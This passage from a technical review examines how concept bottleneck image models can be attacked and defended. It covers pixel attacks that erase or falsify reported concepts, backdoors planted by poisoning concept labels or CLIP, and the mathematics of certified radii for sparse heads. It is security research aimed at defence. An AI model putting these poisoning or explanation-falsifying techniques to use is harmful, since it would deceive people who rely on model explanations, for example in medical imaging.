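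Explanations can change this much without an attacker. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) applied ordinary image corruptions to ImageNet pictures and tested three models. Averaged over corruptions, the strongest ones changed the top-ranked concept in 82–91% of images, depending on the model. On average, fewer than two of the top five concepts remained. Because the predicted class could also change here, this is an easier way to change the concept list than Sinha and colleagues' attack.

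In DCBM, one of the three models, the cause is partly that the model rescales concept values to a standard spread before they reach the head. Each concept's value varies by only about 0.00001 between clean images, so after rescaling, a shift of 0.00001 is as large as a normal difference between two images. Sparse heads usually rely on the same rescaling.

### Why joint training did worse

Erasure attacks succeeded most often against jointly trained models on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlation. A jointly trained unit may learn to respond to features that correlate with the class but have little to do with the concept it is named for. They argue that such a unit is easier to attack.

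They did not measure these correlations, and the argument has a gap. If a unit depends closely on the class, removing its concept should tend to change the class too, which this attacker must avoid. The joint model may simply have been worse at predicting concepts. On birds, its training gave concept errors a weight of only 0.001, and it got 13% of concepts wrong, compared with 7% for the sequential model. Less certain predictions are closer to the cut-off, so a smaller change to the input can flip them.

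The evidence for the difference itself is also mixed. The figures for birds, 66% and 56%, are averages over three runs, with reported spreads of 7 and 4 points. When Sinha and colleagues ran the confounding attack on knee X-rays, it changed the sequential model's concept values by an average of 1.06 and the joint model's by 0.57.

### Training on altered images

Sinha and colleagues think the attacks succeed because the training images leave gaps. A dataset may have many birds with black wings, but not in every size, shape and pose, and the concept predictor has learned little about the missing combinations. Their defence, Robust Concept Learning, tries to fill the gaps with adversarial training. It takes each training image and repeatedly applies

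$$\tilde x\;\leftarrow\;\tilde x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\tilde x}\,\ell(g(\tilde x),c)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image, $c$ the correct concept labels, $\ell$ the concept error and $\eta$ a small step size. Each step makes the concept predictions worse, within a pixel limit. The model then trains on the original and altered images, with the same correct concept labels for both.

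The defence also uses a two-phase schedule. Only the concept predictor learns during the first half of training, and then both stages train together at a lower learning rate. Sinha and colleagues hoped to combine the robustness of sequential training with the accuracy of joint training. With joint training and no defence, an attack could erase 66% of bird concepts. The schedule alone reduced this only to 59%, while adversarial training alone reduced it to 32%. Using both brought the rate down to 23% on birds and 1% on knee X-rays.

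On birds, adversarial training made the predicted concepts harder to change but less accurate even without an attack. Compared with the two-phase schedule alone, it raised the class error from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%, or about 20 wrong answers out of 112 concepts. Opsahl and Antun, whose own CUB models made at least 15 mistakes on about half of the images, describe that many mistakes as roughly what random guessing would achieve, because most concepts are absent from any one bird.

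The X-ray result looks much better. The typical error in the grade rose only from 0.40 to 0.45, and the concept error fell. Under the confounding attack, the defended model's concept values moved by an average of 0.0019, compared with 0.70 with the two-phase schedule alone. The model may be extremely robust, or this search may be unable to find its weak points. Sinha and colleagues trained and tested the defence with the same kind of step-by-step search and did not prove a certified radius, so a different attack might move the concept values more.

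### Keeping the concepts and changing the class

Opsahl and Antun's attack, introduced in the first section, has the opposite aim and fails if any concept crosses the cut-off. At each step, it identifies concepts with values near the cut-off (between about 0.475 and 0.525 in the CUB experiments). If a pixel's change would push one of these concepts towards the cut-off, the attack reverses that change and shrinks it to a tenth of its size.

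Opsahl and Antun tested the search on CUB and ConceptShapes, their own collection of drawings in which the class is a pair of shapes and the concepts are features such as colour and stripes. On CUB, it took at most 300 steps of 0.000075 each, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.0225. They compared the search with an ordinary attack, which they counted as successful only if it happened to leave every reported concept unchanged.

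| Class changed, concepts unchanged | Concept-preserving attack | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (112 concepts, 200 classes) | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes (5 concepts, 10 classes) | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes (9 concepts, 21 classes) | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The attack depends on the head receiving unrounded concept values while the reader sees only rounded ones. If the model rounded each value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, two images with the same reported concepts would give the head identical inputs, and the attack's success rate would be zero.

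However, a successful attack does not prove that the model leaks class information. A value of 0.6 for "crested head" may reflect real uncertainty about a crest half hidden by a leaf, and an attacker can exploit that value too. Leakage or poor concept predictions may still make the attack easier. The models learned the ConceptShapes concepts well and the CUB concepts badly, and the attack worked best on CUB.

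Opsahl and Antun also tried rounding the values, which substantially reduced the ordinary CBM's accuracy on CUB. An attacker can still push a concept across the cut-off, and rounding makes the effect on the head larger. If the toy model rounds its values, lowering "crested head" from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to turn the cardinal into a tanager. But the crest would then disappear from the explanation, so the reader would have a chance to notice. Showing readers the decimal values would give them a similar chance without rounding, provided they know how to interpret a value of 0.51 for the crest.

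### Whether CBMs are harder to manipulate than other interpretable models

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) recommends considering CBMs for secure applications, after showing that prototype networks, an alternative design, can be manipulated. Prototype networks explain a prediction by showing stored patches of other images that resemble parts of the new one. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the stored bird patches in several such networks with patches from photographs of cars, then trained the networks further. One network recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a headlight. The best network still identified bird species with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% before the swap.

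They also planted backdoors in prototype networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned during training, that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Here the trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image, and it changed the prediction about 85% of the time. Some explanations did not highlight the patch, and others highlighted plausible evidence for the wrong answer.

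Baniecki and Biecek argue that CBMs would resist both attacks better. A CBM has no stored patches to swap, and the concept labels determine what each unit learns to predict. A backdoor should also be easier to discover, because a person can compare a named concept with the picture. A dermatologist can check whether a lesion has an irregular border, but a highlighted patch gives her nothing specific to check. They add that CBMs have "controllable sparsity", which might avoid the redundant features they found in prototype networks.

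They did not test any of this on a CBM. The argument about labels is reasonable when people supply them, but many recent CBMs get their concepts and labels from other models. The "bird pizza" experiment showed how little such labels can constrain a unit, and Baniecki and Biecek themselves suggest automated labelling as a likely target for attackers. The argument about comparing concepts with the picture assumes that somebody does it, and few people would check 112 concepts, though they might well check five. This may be the best security argument for short explanations, since they make a false concept easier to catch, even if no harder to create.

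### Backdoors in the concept labels

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already built a backdoor attack on CBMs, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, when Baniecki and Biecek wrote that nobody had studied such attacks. The attacker edits a small share of the training examples, setting a group of concept labels to a fixed pattern and changing the class label to a target class. The model learns to associate the pattern with that class. The photographs stay the same, so inspecting them does not reveal the attack.

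On CUB, the pattern covered 20 of 116 concepts. When the attacker altered 2% of the training examples, the stronger version of the attack made the model classify 78% of the test examples with the pattern as the target class. Accuracy on normal examples fell only from 80.7% to 80.3%. Altering 10% raised the success rate to 93% but lowered normal accuracy to 75.5%. On AwA, a set of animal photographs with 85 concepts, success rates were lower, at 25% and 65%.

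These figures come from a concept-space attack, in which Lai and colleagues wrote the pattern directly into the concept values at test time. They acknowledge that a real attacker could not do this, and assume that some image-editing model could produce a picture with the right concepts. Sinha and colleagues showed that pixel changes can alter many concepts at once, but producing a specific pattern across 20 of them may be much harder than disrupting whichever ones are easiest to change.

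The backdoor may also be easier to find than Lai and colleagues suggest. CUB has about 30 training images per species, and altering 2% of the training set moves about 120 more images into the target species. This makes the target class five times as large as the others, which anyone who counted the images in each class would notice.

People who looked only at the concept values did badly, though. Three computer-vision experts tried to pick out the 30 altered examples in a set of 60. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of altered examples they found with the share of their picks that were right, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. The best expert barely beat the 0.667 that comes from calling every example altered.

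Lai and colleagues attribute some of this difficulty to sparsity, by which they mean that most concepts are absent from a typical example or, in some datasets, present in it. They did not test this, and sparsity seems at least as likely to reduce the difficulty. In data where most concepts are absent, their simpler attack marks the chosen ones as present, and 20 additional concepts should stand out more when few others are present. The experts may have struggled mainly because each example had 116 labels to check.

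*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that sorts the concepts into groups with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. Each concept belongs to one group, so a trigger made of two concepts can appear in the inputs of at most two classifiers. If six of seven classifiers vote for the right class, that class still wins by four votes to three after two of them switch. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain number of trigger concepts, and a trigger of 20 concepts could reach every group. The false class labels also end up in every group's training data, including groups that contain none of the trigger concepts.

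Voting is difficult to combine with a short explanation because it protects the prediction by spreading the decision over many groups of concepts, while a sparse head bases the decision on a few.

An attacker might be able to change the concepts a model reports without altering the concept labels. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) concerns backdoors in CLIP, which many CBMs use to compute their concept values.

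### What a sparse head leaves exposed

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that CBMs are especially vulnerable to concept attacks because the concept space is sparse. They cite no experiment for this. They seem to mean that the training examples cover the space thinly, leaving gaps that Robust Concept Learning tries to fill. A model can have such gaps regardless of how many concepts its head uses per class.

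No experiment in this section varied the size of the vocabulary, the number of weights or the number of active units while keeping everything else the same, so any conclusion about sparsity has to be inferred from how the attacks work. Sinha and colleagues' datasets have 10, 12 and 112 concepts, and Opsahl and Antun's have 5, 9 and 112, but the images and classes differ as well. Lai and colleagues varied the number of concepts in the trigger, not in the model.

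A zero weight makes a reported concept easier to falsify without changing the predicted class. Suppose a sparse head gives "red breast" a weight of zero for every class. The concept predictor still computes a value for it, and the model may still report it, but changing that value cannot change any class score. The attacker's only difficulty is that changing the pixels may also change concepts with nonzero weights.

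This matters less if the explanation shows only contributions, because a concept with zero weight would not appear. To falsify an explanation with five contributions, the attacker would have to change concepts that affect the score, and changing them too much would also change the class. A sparse head may well help in this case, but none of these studies tested this. Deleting a concept from the vocabulary also removes it as a target, since the model no longer reports it.

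Making the class harder to change can make the explanation easier to falsify. In the toy model, confounding both the crest and the wings reduces the cardinal's lead by 3.6, which changes the class because the lead is only 3.0. If the lead were 4.0, the attacker could falsify both concepts and the model would still predict a cardinal. The stability training proposed by Sridhar can have the same drawback. It increases the change in concept values needed to alter the class, so an attacker can change the concepts more while keeping the class the same.

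## How the number of concepts used changes the effort an attack needs

A short calculation gives the exact size of the smallest change in concept values that makes a linear head predict a different class. This size depends on the margin and on how the head spreads its weights over the concepts, so a head that uses fewer concepts can be easier or harder to attack.

### The smallest change that flips a linear head

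Suppose the head predicts class $y$, and $r$ is a rival class. Let $v = w_y - w_r$ be the difference between their two rows of weights, and $m$ the margin between their scores. If an attacker adds $\delta_j$ to each concept value, the margin becomes

$$m+\sum_j v_j\,\delta_j .$$

The attack succeeds when this reaches zero, counting a tie as a success. The cheapest way to get there depends on how one measures the change:

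- If no single concept may move by more than a set amount, the attacker moves every concept by that amount, each in the direction that hurts the predicted class. A shift of one unit lowers the margin by $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, so the attacker needs a shift of $m/\|v\|_1$.
- If the Euclidean length counts, the attacker moves each concept in proportion to its weight and needs a length of $m/\|v\|_2$.
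- If the sum of all the changes counts, the attacker spends everything on the concept with the largest weight and needs $m/\|v\|_\infty$.

The norm in each denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Each formula gives the size of the smallest successful attack in concept space, which is also the certified radius because no smaller change can succeed.

In the cardinal example from the first section, the margin over the tanager is 3.0 and $v$ is $(0, 5, -5)$. The formulas give 0.3, 0.42 and 0.6. These are the sizes of the two attacks described there, so no smaller attacks would have worked.

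An attacker who can reach the controls for correcting concepts may prefer to flip whole concepts between present and absent. If concept values $c_j$ lie between 0 and 1, erasing a concept with a positive $v_j$ lowers the margin by $c_j v_j$, and adding one with a negative $v_j$ lowers it by $(1-c_j)|v_j|$. Summing these reductions from largest to smallest until they reach the margin gives the fewest flips needed. Erasing the cardinal's crest removes 4.0 and adding black wings removes 4.5, so either flip is enough.

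With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for every rival and takes the smallest result. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the inputs that produce one predicted class fill a region with flat sides, and the smallest attack goes straight to the nearest side. The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a third species scores 4.0 below the cardinal, but its $v$ has an L1 norm of 20. Shifting each concept by 0.2 is then enough to reach it, compared with 0.3 for the tanager.

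These formulas use the difference between two rows of weights, whereas NEC counts the non-zero weights in individual rows. With five non-zero weights per class, $v$ can have up to ten non-zero entries. It has fewer if a concept has the same weight for both classes, as "red breast" does for the cardinal and tanager.

Sridhar uses the Euclidean formula for attacks that target a particular class. That class must also score higher than all the others, so his full algorithm looks for a change that puts it ahead of each of them by the same tiny amount. This is stricter than necessary, because the target class could be ahead of some classes by more. The change it finds can therefore be longer than the shortest one that works, and a robustness score based on it may then be too high.

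### Three heads with the same margin

Three hypothetical heads all predict the right class with a margin of 1 on an image where every concept is present with a value of 1. The first has two non-zero entries in $v$, each 0.5. The second has ten, each 0.1. The third has the same ten plus ninety more, half of them 0.05 and half −0.05, which cancel out on this image.

| Non-zero entries in $v$ | Shift needed if every concept may move | Euclidean length needed | Whole concepts to flip |
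|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Ten of 0.1, ninety of ±0.05 | 0.18 | 1.75 | 10 |

Going from a hundred concepts to ten makes the head much harder to attack by the first measure and nearly twice as hard by the second. The ninety small weights this removes contributed nothing to the margin, but an attacker could use each of them to reduce it.

Going from ten concepts to two has the opposite effect. The shift stays the same, the Euclidean length falls by more than half, and an attacker needs two flips instead of ten. All ten weights supported the prediction, and the cut concentrated the same support in two. In general, if $k$ equal weights share a margin of 1, the shift is 1, the Euclidean length is $\sqrt{k}$ and the number of flips is $k$, so using fewer concepts never makes the attack harder in this case.

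The third row applies when the attacker can raise a concept above 1, which is possible if the head takes raw scores. If the values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can only lower the positive concepts, and the effort values rise to 0.31 and 2.17, still below those of the ten-concept head.

Training without a penalty can plausibly produce weights that cancel each other. If a vocabulary contains both "red breast" and "red chest", a dense head could give them weights of 3 and −3 with almost no effect on ordinary images, because the two concept values rise and fall together. An attacker who raised one value by 0.1 and lowered the other by 0.1 could change the score by 0.6. An L1 penalty would remove most of this cancellation, since a pair of large opposing weights adds a lot to the penalty and barely changes the score on ordinary images.

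There is also evidence that relying on fewer features makes a model more fragile. In the ImageNet experiment by Wong and colleagues described earlier, removing each class's ten largest weights hurt the sparse head far more than the dense one. The experiment was designed to test explanations, and it deleted weights rather than changing features as an attack would. But an attacker who could suppress a few features would presumably find the sparse head easier to attack.

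The same relationship applies when an expert corrects a model. De Santis and colleagues' skin-lesion model gave the right diagnosis once someone set one false concept to zero. An attacker who can edit concepts can also make such a model wrong with a single edit.

### What the L1 penalty protects against

The elastic-net penalty shrinks the weights, but smaller weights alone do not make a head more robust. Halving every weight halves both the margin and the norm, so the radius stays the same. The penalty can help because training also rewards a large margin. Together, they favor heads that produce a large margin with little total weight, which discourages weights that cancel.

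Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, made this connection exact for the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. In the terms of a CBM, let $C$ be a table of concept values with one row per training image and one column per concept, $w$ the weights and $t$ the numbers to predict. Suppose an adversary may disturb each column $j$ by any $\Delta_j$ with a Euclidean length of at most $\rho_j$. The worst error the adversary can cause is

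$$\max_{\|\Delta_j\|_2\le \rho_j}\|t-(C+\Delta)w\|_2 \;=\; \|t-Cw\|_2+\sum_j \rho_j\,|w_j| .$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary error plus a weighted L1 penalty. The penalty arises because the adversary does best by moving every column in the direction that increases the existing errors. Each column's change then adds $\rho_j|w_j|$ to the length of the error vector, and these lengths add up because the changes all point the same way. Minimising the worst case therefore gives the same weights as the Lasso, apart from a change in the strength of the penalty.

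Robustness also explains why the Lasso produces zeros. Xu and colleagues prove that a feature can get zero weight if some allowed disturbance would make it irrelevant. A concept weakly related to the class is easy to make irrelevant, so its weight becomes zero.

The elastic net used in most sparse heads has a similar interpretation. According to *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014), its L1 part corresponds to disturbances of separate features and its L2 part to a disturbance of the whole data table. The L1 part usually has a 99% share, so designers of CBMs are preparing almost entirely for disturbances of separate features.

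This theorem is good theoretical support for the view that sparse heads are robust, but its scope is limited. It covers disturbances to concept values in the training data, not to pixels, and each concept's budget is shared across all the images. For a concept's value to move by up to 0.1 in each of 6,000 images, its budget has to be about 7.7.

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), which restates the theorem, concludes that the best strategy under attack is to rely only on the most stable features. This is true only if the budgets reflect how stable each feature is. The ordinary Lasso gives every feature the same budget, so a concept that an attacker can change by altering a few pixels receives the same penalty as one that hardly moves. The fragile concept will keep a large weight if it predicts the class well. The theorem allows different budgets, so a designer could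 measure how easily each concept moves and penalise the fragile ones more. That might produce a sparse head with a better claim to robustness.

### When evenly spread weights are safer

The best penalty on a classifier's weights depends on the attack. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applies a related theorem by Xu and colleagues to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to favour a wide margin. In each case, the best penalty is the dual of the norm that measures the attack.

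| What the attacker tries to keep small | Matching penalty on the weights | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Few non-zero weights |
| Euclidean length of the change | Euclidean length of the weights (L2) | Many small weights |
| Total change, usually to few features | Largest absolute weight ($L_\infty$) | Many weights of equal size |

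An L1 penalty is the right choice against an attacker who shifts every concept slightly, but not against one who flips a few. The best classifier against flips is not sparse, because it spreads its weights evenly so that no small group of concepts can decide the outcome.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on two tasks where attackers do, in practice, change a few whole features. One was detecting spam from the presence or absence of 200 words. The other was detecting malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords, which an attacker can add but cannot easily remove without breaking the file. They trained classifiers with five penalties and measured how well each worked as the attacker changed more features. The classifier with the $L_\infty$ penalty deteriorated most slowly.

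They also proposed a compromise, which mixes the L1 and $L_\infty$ penalties:

$$(1-\rho)\,\|w\|_1+\rho\,\|w\|_\infty .$$

Here $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and raising it makes the classifier more secure but less sparse. Classifiers trained this way had far fewer non-zero weights than those trained with the pure $L_\infty$ penalty and still resisted the attacks reasonably well. A CBM designer worried about flipped concepts could try the same mixture on the head.

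When an attacker altered an image of a handwritten 9 so that the classifier would read it as an 8, the ranking of the penalties depended on the type of attack. Classifiers trained with the $L_\infty$ and mixed penalties better resisted changes to a few pixels, while those trained with the L2 and elastic-net penalties better resisted changes of limited Euclidean length. Demontis and colleagues did not test attacks limited by the largest change to any feature, the kind an L1 penalty should handle best. Their results therefore don't fairly test sparse heads in general, but they show that sparsity can be a weakness against a realistic attacker.

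To tune their classifiers, they measured how evenly a classifier spreads its weights as $\|w\|_1/(d\,\|w\|_\infty)$, where $d$ is the number of features. This score can mislead. Over a vocabulary of 100 concepts, the ten-weight head above scores 0.10 and the hundred-weight head scores 0.55, yet an attack on either one needs ten flips, because the weights that account for the higher score don't protect the prediction.

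Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, reach a similar split between measures by another route. They consider two equally common classes, with average inputs $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ among the correctly classified examples, and a linear classifier that is right with probability $t$ on each. Let $r_2$ be the average Euclidean distance an attack must cover, counting misclassified examples as zero, and $r_\infty$ the accuracy when every feature may shift by $\epsilon$. Then

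$$r_2=\frac t2\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2},\qquad r_\infty\le\frac t2\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

For a given accuracy and class averages, the Euclidean distance is greatest when $w$ points along the difference between the averages. If the classes differ a little in many features, this $w$ is dense, and deleting weights moves it away from the best direction. In the formula for $r_\infty$, a smaller L1 norm gives a larger value, which tends to favour sparse weights. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the accuracy under attack, so a classifier with a high limit could still do badly.

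Guo and colleagues also studied deep networks and found that moderate sparsity improved robustness by both measures, while too much sparsity reduced it. Their theorem for this case shows that randomly deleting more connections lowers a bound on how fast the class scores can change. Deletions can also reduce the margin, which the theorem does not cover, so the theorem alone is not enough to determine when sparsity starts to do harm. The finding is more relevant to the concept predictor, which is a deep network, than to a linear head.

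### Why an unstable training method is a separate problem

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves that a learning algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable, where "stable" means that removing one training example hardly changes the finished model's predictions. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the input, so it doesn't settle whether sparsity makes a model easier to attack.

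Their earlier paper on the Lasso contains a simple version of the proof. If "red breast" and "red chest" have identical values for every image in a training set, the Lasso can put all the weight on either one, since the error and the penalty are the same. Suppose the training set also includes an image in which "red breast" is 0, "red chest" is 1 and the right answer is 0. Putting the weight on "red breast" fits this image perfectly. If the image is removed, putting the weight on "red chest" becomes an equally good solution, but a model that does so will get the removed image wrong by the full amount of the weight.

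Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so the formulas for the radius still apply. The two possible heads, one using "red breast" and the other "red chest", would be equally hard to attack in concept space. The theorem therefore isn't evidence that sparse heads are easier to fool with altered images.

This instability matters more for explanations and for attackers who can tamper with the training data. Two nearly identical training sets could produce models that explain the same bird with different concepts, and an attacker could determine which concepts are used by planting a single image. The elastic net reduces this problem because its L2 part divides the weight equally between two identical concepts. However, the protection may be weak when the concepts are merely similar, since the L2 part has only a 1% share of the penalty.

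### From concept values to pixels

Most attackers can change only the image, so the cost that matters is in pixels. For a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$, the concept values change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the concept predictor. This is a table of how fast each concept value responds to each pixel, and each of its rows is the gradient of one concept. The margin then changes by about $v^\top J\delta$, and the formulas become

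$$\frac{m}{\|J^\top v\|_1}\quad\text{(largest change to any pixel)},\qquad \frac{m}{\|J^\top v\|_2}\quad\text{(Euclidean length)}.$$

The vector $J^\top v$ is the weighted sum of the concepts' gradients. Its length depends on how long the gradients are and whether they point in similar directions. The table below gives the Euclidean size of the input change an attack needs for each of the three heads when every gradient has length 1.

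| Non-zero entries in $v$ | All gradients identical | All gradients at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Ten of 0.1, ninety of ±0.05 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

If all the concepts respond to the same pixels in the same way, the three heads are equally easy to attack. Ten concepts then protect no better than two, because one change to the image moves them all. The ninety useless weights do not make the attack easier, because the attacker cannot push their concepts in different directions.

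Models trained on CUB may be close to the left-hand column. Saralajew and colleagues concluded that these models recognise the species before the concepts. If so, an attack that makes the network mistake the bird for another species would change many concepts together.

The size of the gradients matters just as much. If the gradients in the two-concept head had a length of 0.1 instead of 1, the effort needed to attack it would rise to 10 and 14.1, far above the values for the other heads. With the one-unit code for 200 species, by contrast, even a concept predictor with small gradients would offer little protection. So a designer cannot tell from the number of concepts which of two models is harder to attack through the image.

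Concept-space radii also depend on the units of the concept values. If a designer doubles every concept value and halves every weight, the class scores stay the same, but the radius in concept space doubles. The Jacobian doubles as well, so an attack still needs the same change in pixels. It is therefore risky to compare concept-space radii between models that scale their concepts differently.

Sridhar relates image space to concept space with a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the concepts can move per unit of change in the image. Sridhar correctly concludes that an attacker must change the image by at least $d/L$ to move the concepts by a distance $d$. A large radius in concept space therefore guarantees some robustness in pixels if $L$ is small.

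He goes further and states that a larger concept change must also need a larger change to the image, which does not follow. Suppose that "red breast" moves by 1 for each unit of change in some pixel, while "hooked beak" moves by only 0.01 for each unit of change in another. Moving "red breast" by 0.5 then takes a pixel change of 0.5, but moving "hooked beak" by only 0.1 takes a pixel change of 10. A defence that makes attackers move the concepts further could therefore fail to make the attack harder in pixels if attackers can still use concepts that move easily.

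### Sparse components and their certificates

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) report theory and experiments in favour of sparsity in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. Their models reduce each image to 100 to 200 numbers, called components, and classify it from those. The components come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across the images, or from sparse PCA, which restricts each sum to few pixels. For handwritten digits, each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights.

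Their sparsity is in the map from pixels to components. The equivalent in a CBM would be a concept predictor in which each concept depends on few pixels, not a small vocabulary or a sparse head. The components also have no names.

If $W$ is the map from pixels to components and $u$ holds the weights of a linear head for two classes, the certified radii are

$$\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_2}$$

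for the largest change to any pixel and for the Euclidean length. These are the pixel formulas above with $W$ in place of the Jacobian, and they are exact because the map is linear. For more than two classes, Steunou and colleagues replace $u$ with the difference between two classes' weights, and the prediction is safe if every rival passes the test.

They then argue that setting entries of $W$ to zero shrinks both denominators. This can be true when an attack is measured by its largest change to any pixel. A component of Euclidean length 1 that weights all 784 pixels of a digit equally has an L1 norm of 28. If it uses only 39 pixels, or 5%, the norm is 6.2, and the certified radius for the same margin is about 4.5 times as large.

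This advantage can disappear when the head combines many components. Suppose twenty sparse components each cover a separate group of 39 pixels, and the head gives them equal weights that form a vector of length 1. Together they cover 780 pixels, and $\|W^\top u\|_1$ rises back to 27.9, close to the maximum of 28 for dense PCA components. Limiting each component to a few pixels may therefore achieve little unless the head also uses few components.

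The argument about Euclidean length is wrong, because sparsity cannot push the operator norm of $W$ below what ordinary PCA achieves. Ordinary PCA requires its components to have length 1 and be at right angles, so $WW^\top = I$. Therefore $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$ for every $u$, and $W$ has an operator norm of 1, meaning that it never lengthens a vector. Sparse PCA also gives each component length 1, but does not require right angles. The operator norm of its $W$ is at least 1, because a head that uses a single component already reaches that value, and overlap between components can push it higher. If two components have a dot product of 0.6 and the head weights them equally, the norm of $W^\top u$ is 1.26 times that of $u$.

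The ratio would be smaller for some heads. For example, it is 0.63 with opposite weights on the same two components. But a smaller ratio depends on how the head uses the overlap, and zeros in $W$ do not guarantee it.

Sparse PCA still resisted attacks better than ordinary PCA in experiments. Steunou and colleagues fed the components into a small neural network, and attacked models trained on handwritten digits and on greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. When a one-step attack could change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Multi-step attacks produced the same ranking. The advantage was only slight under an attack that tries random changes to square patches and does not use the network's gradients.

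Sparse PCA also did better under Euclidean limits, especially on the photographs. The theory does not explain this result. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity improves the certificates only for a given margin, and that the exact certificates do not cover the neural networks they tested. Sparse components may have led to larger margins, or to networks whose outputs change more slowly.

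In both methods, using more components raised accuracy on unaltered images and slightly reduced robustness. Changing the number of components is the closest this experiment comes to changing the vocabulary size of a CBM. The result is weak evidence that a smaller vocabulary would make a CBM more robust, because adding a named concept is different from adding the next most variable pattern of pixels.

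### Removing the parts of an image that carry only the attack

The clearest case of sparsity removing an attacker's leverage without removing the classifier's margin is a front end that sparsifies the input. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that a natural image is usually a sum of a few patterns from a fixed set, such as wavelets, which are small local ripples. The front end rewrites the image in terms of $N$ patterns, keeps the $K$ largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and passes the result to a classifier. If the original image uses only $K$ patterns, this leaves it unchanged. The attacker's change is spread over all $N$ patterns, so most of it is removed.

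They prove that for a linear classifier with random weights, the front end, which keeps $K$ of $N$ coefficients, reduces the effect of an attack to about $K/N$ of its original size if the attacker does not know about the defence. Keeping 2% of the coefficients would cut the effect to about a fiftieth. If the attacker does know, the reduction is smaller by a factor that grows slowly with $N$, provided that each pattern covers a small area.

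*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on handwritten digits. A linear classifier had to tell 3s from 7s while the attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.12 of its range. A neural network had to recognise all ten digits with changes of up to 0.25.

| Accuracy | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no front end | 98.2% | 99.38% |
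| Attack, no front end | 0% | 8.87% |
| Attack, front end, attacker unaware of it | 97.31% | 88.76% |
| Attack, front end, attacker aware of it | 94.62% | 84.04% |

These gains are large, but the theory holds only if the attack leaves the set of $K$ retained patterns unchanged. Marzi and colleagues show that the set stays the same if the smallest retained coefficient is more than $2\epsilon M$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change to any pixel and $M$ is the largest L1 norm of any pattern. The factor is 2 because an attacker can lower a retained coefficient and raise a discarded one at the same time. The informed attacker in the table treats the set as fixed, so an attack that tries to change it might do more damage.

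The front end keeps a different set of patterns for each image, so it is a form of activation sparsity. A head with fixed zero weights has no such set for an attacker to disturb. The theorem also assumes random weights, most of which are unrelated to the patterns in a given image. A classifier whose training has already removed its useless weights would gain less from the front end. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) extend the argument to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* by treating the networks as linear for small changes. This works as long as few of the network's units switch on or off, and they note that an attacker may sometimes do better with one large change that switches many units at once.

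## Whether a concept bottleneck makes class predictions more robust

The formulas in the previous section compare one linear head with another, so they can't be used to determine whether a CBM's class predictions are harder to change than an ordinary classifier's. Experiments on that question seem to disagree. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) reports that CBMs resist attacks better than ordinary networks. Others, including Sinha and colleagues, see the bottleneck as an extra point of attack.

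### The evidence in favour of a bottleneck

Rasheed and colleagues trained a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary convolutional network separately on CUB and ConceptMNIST. All three had the same layers, so on CUB the ordinary network also passed everything through 112 units, but only the CBMs learned to match those units to concept labels. They attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of step-by-step pixel search that Sinha and colleagues used, but aimed at the class prediction.

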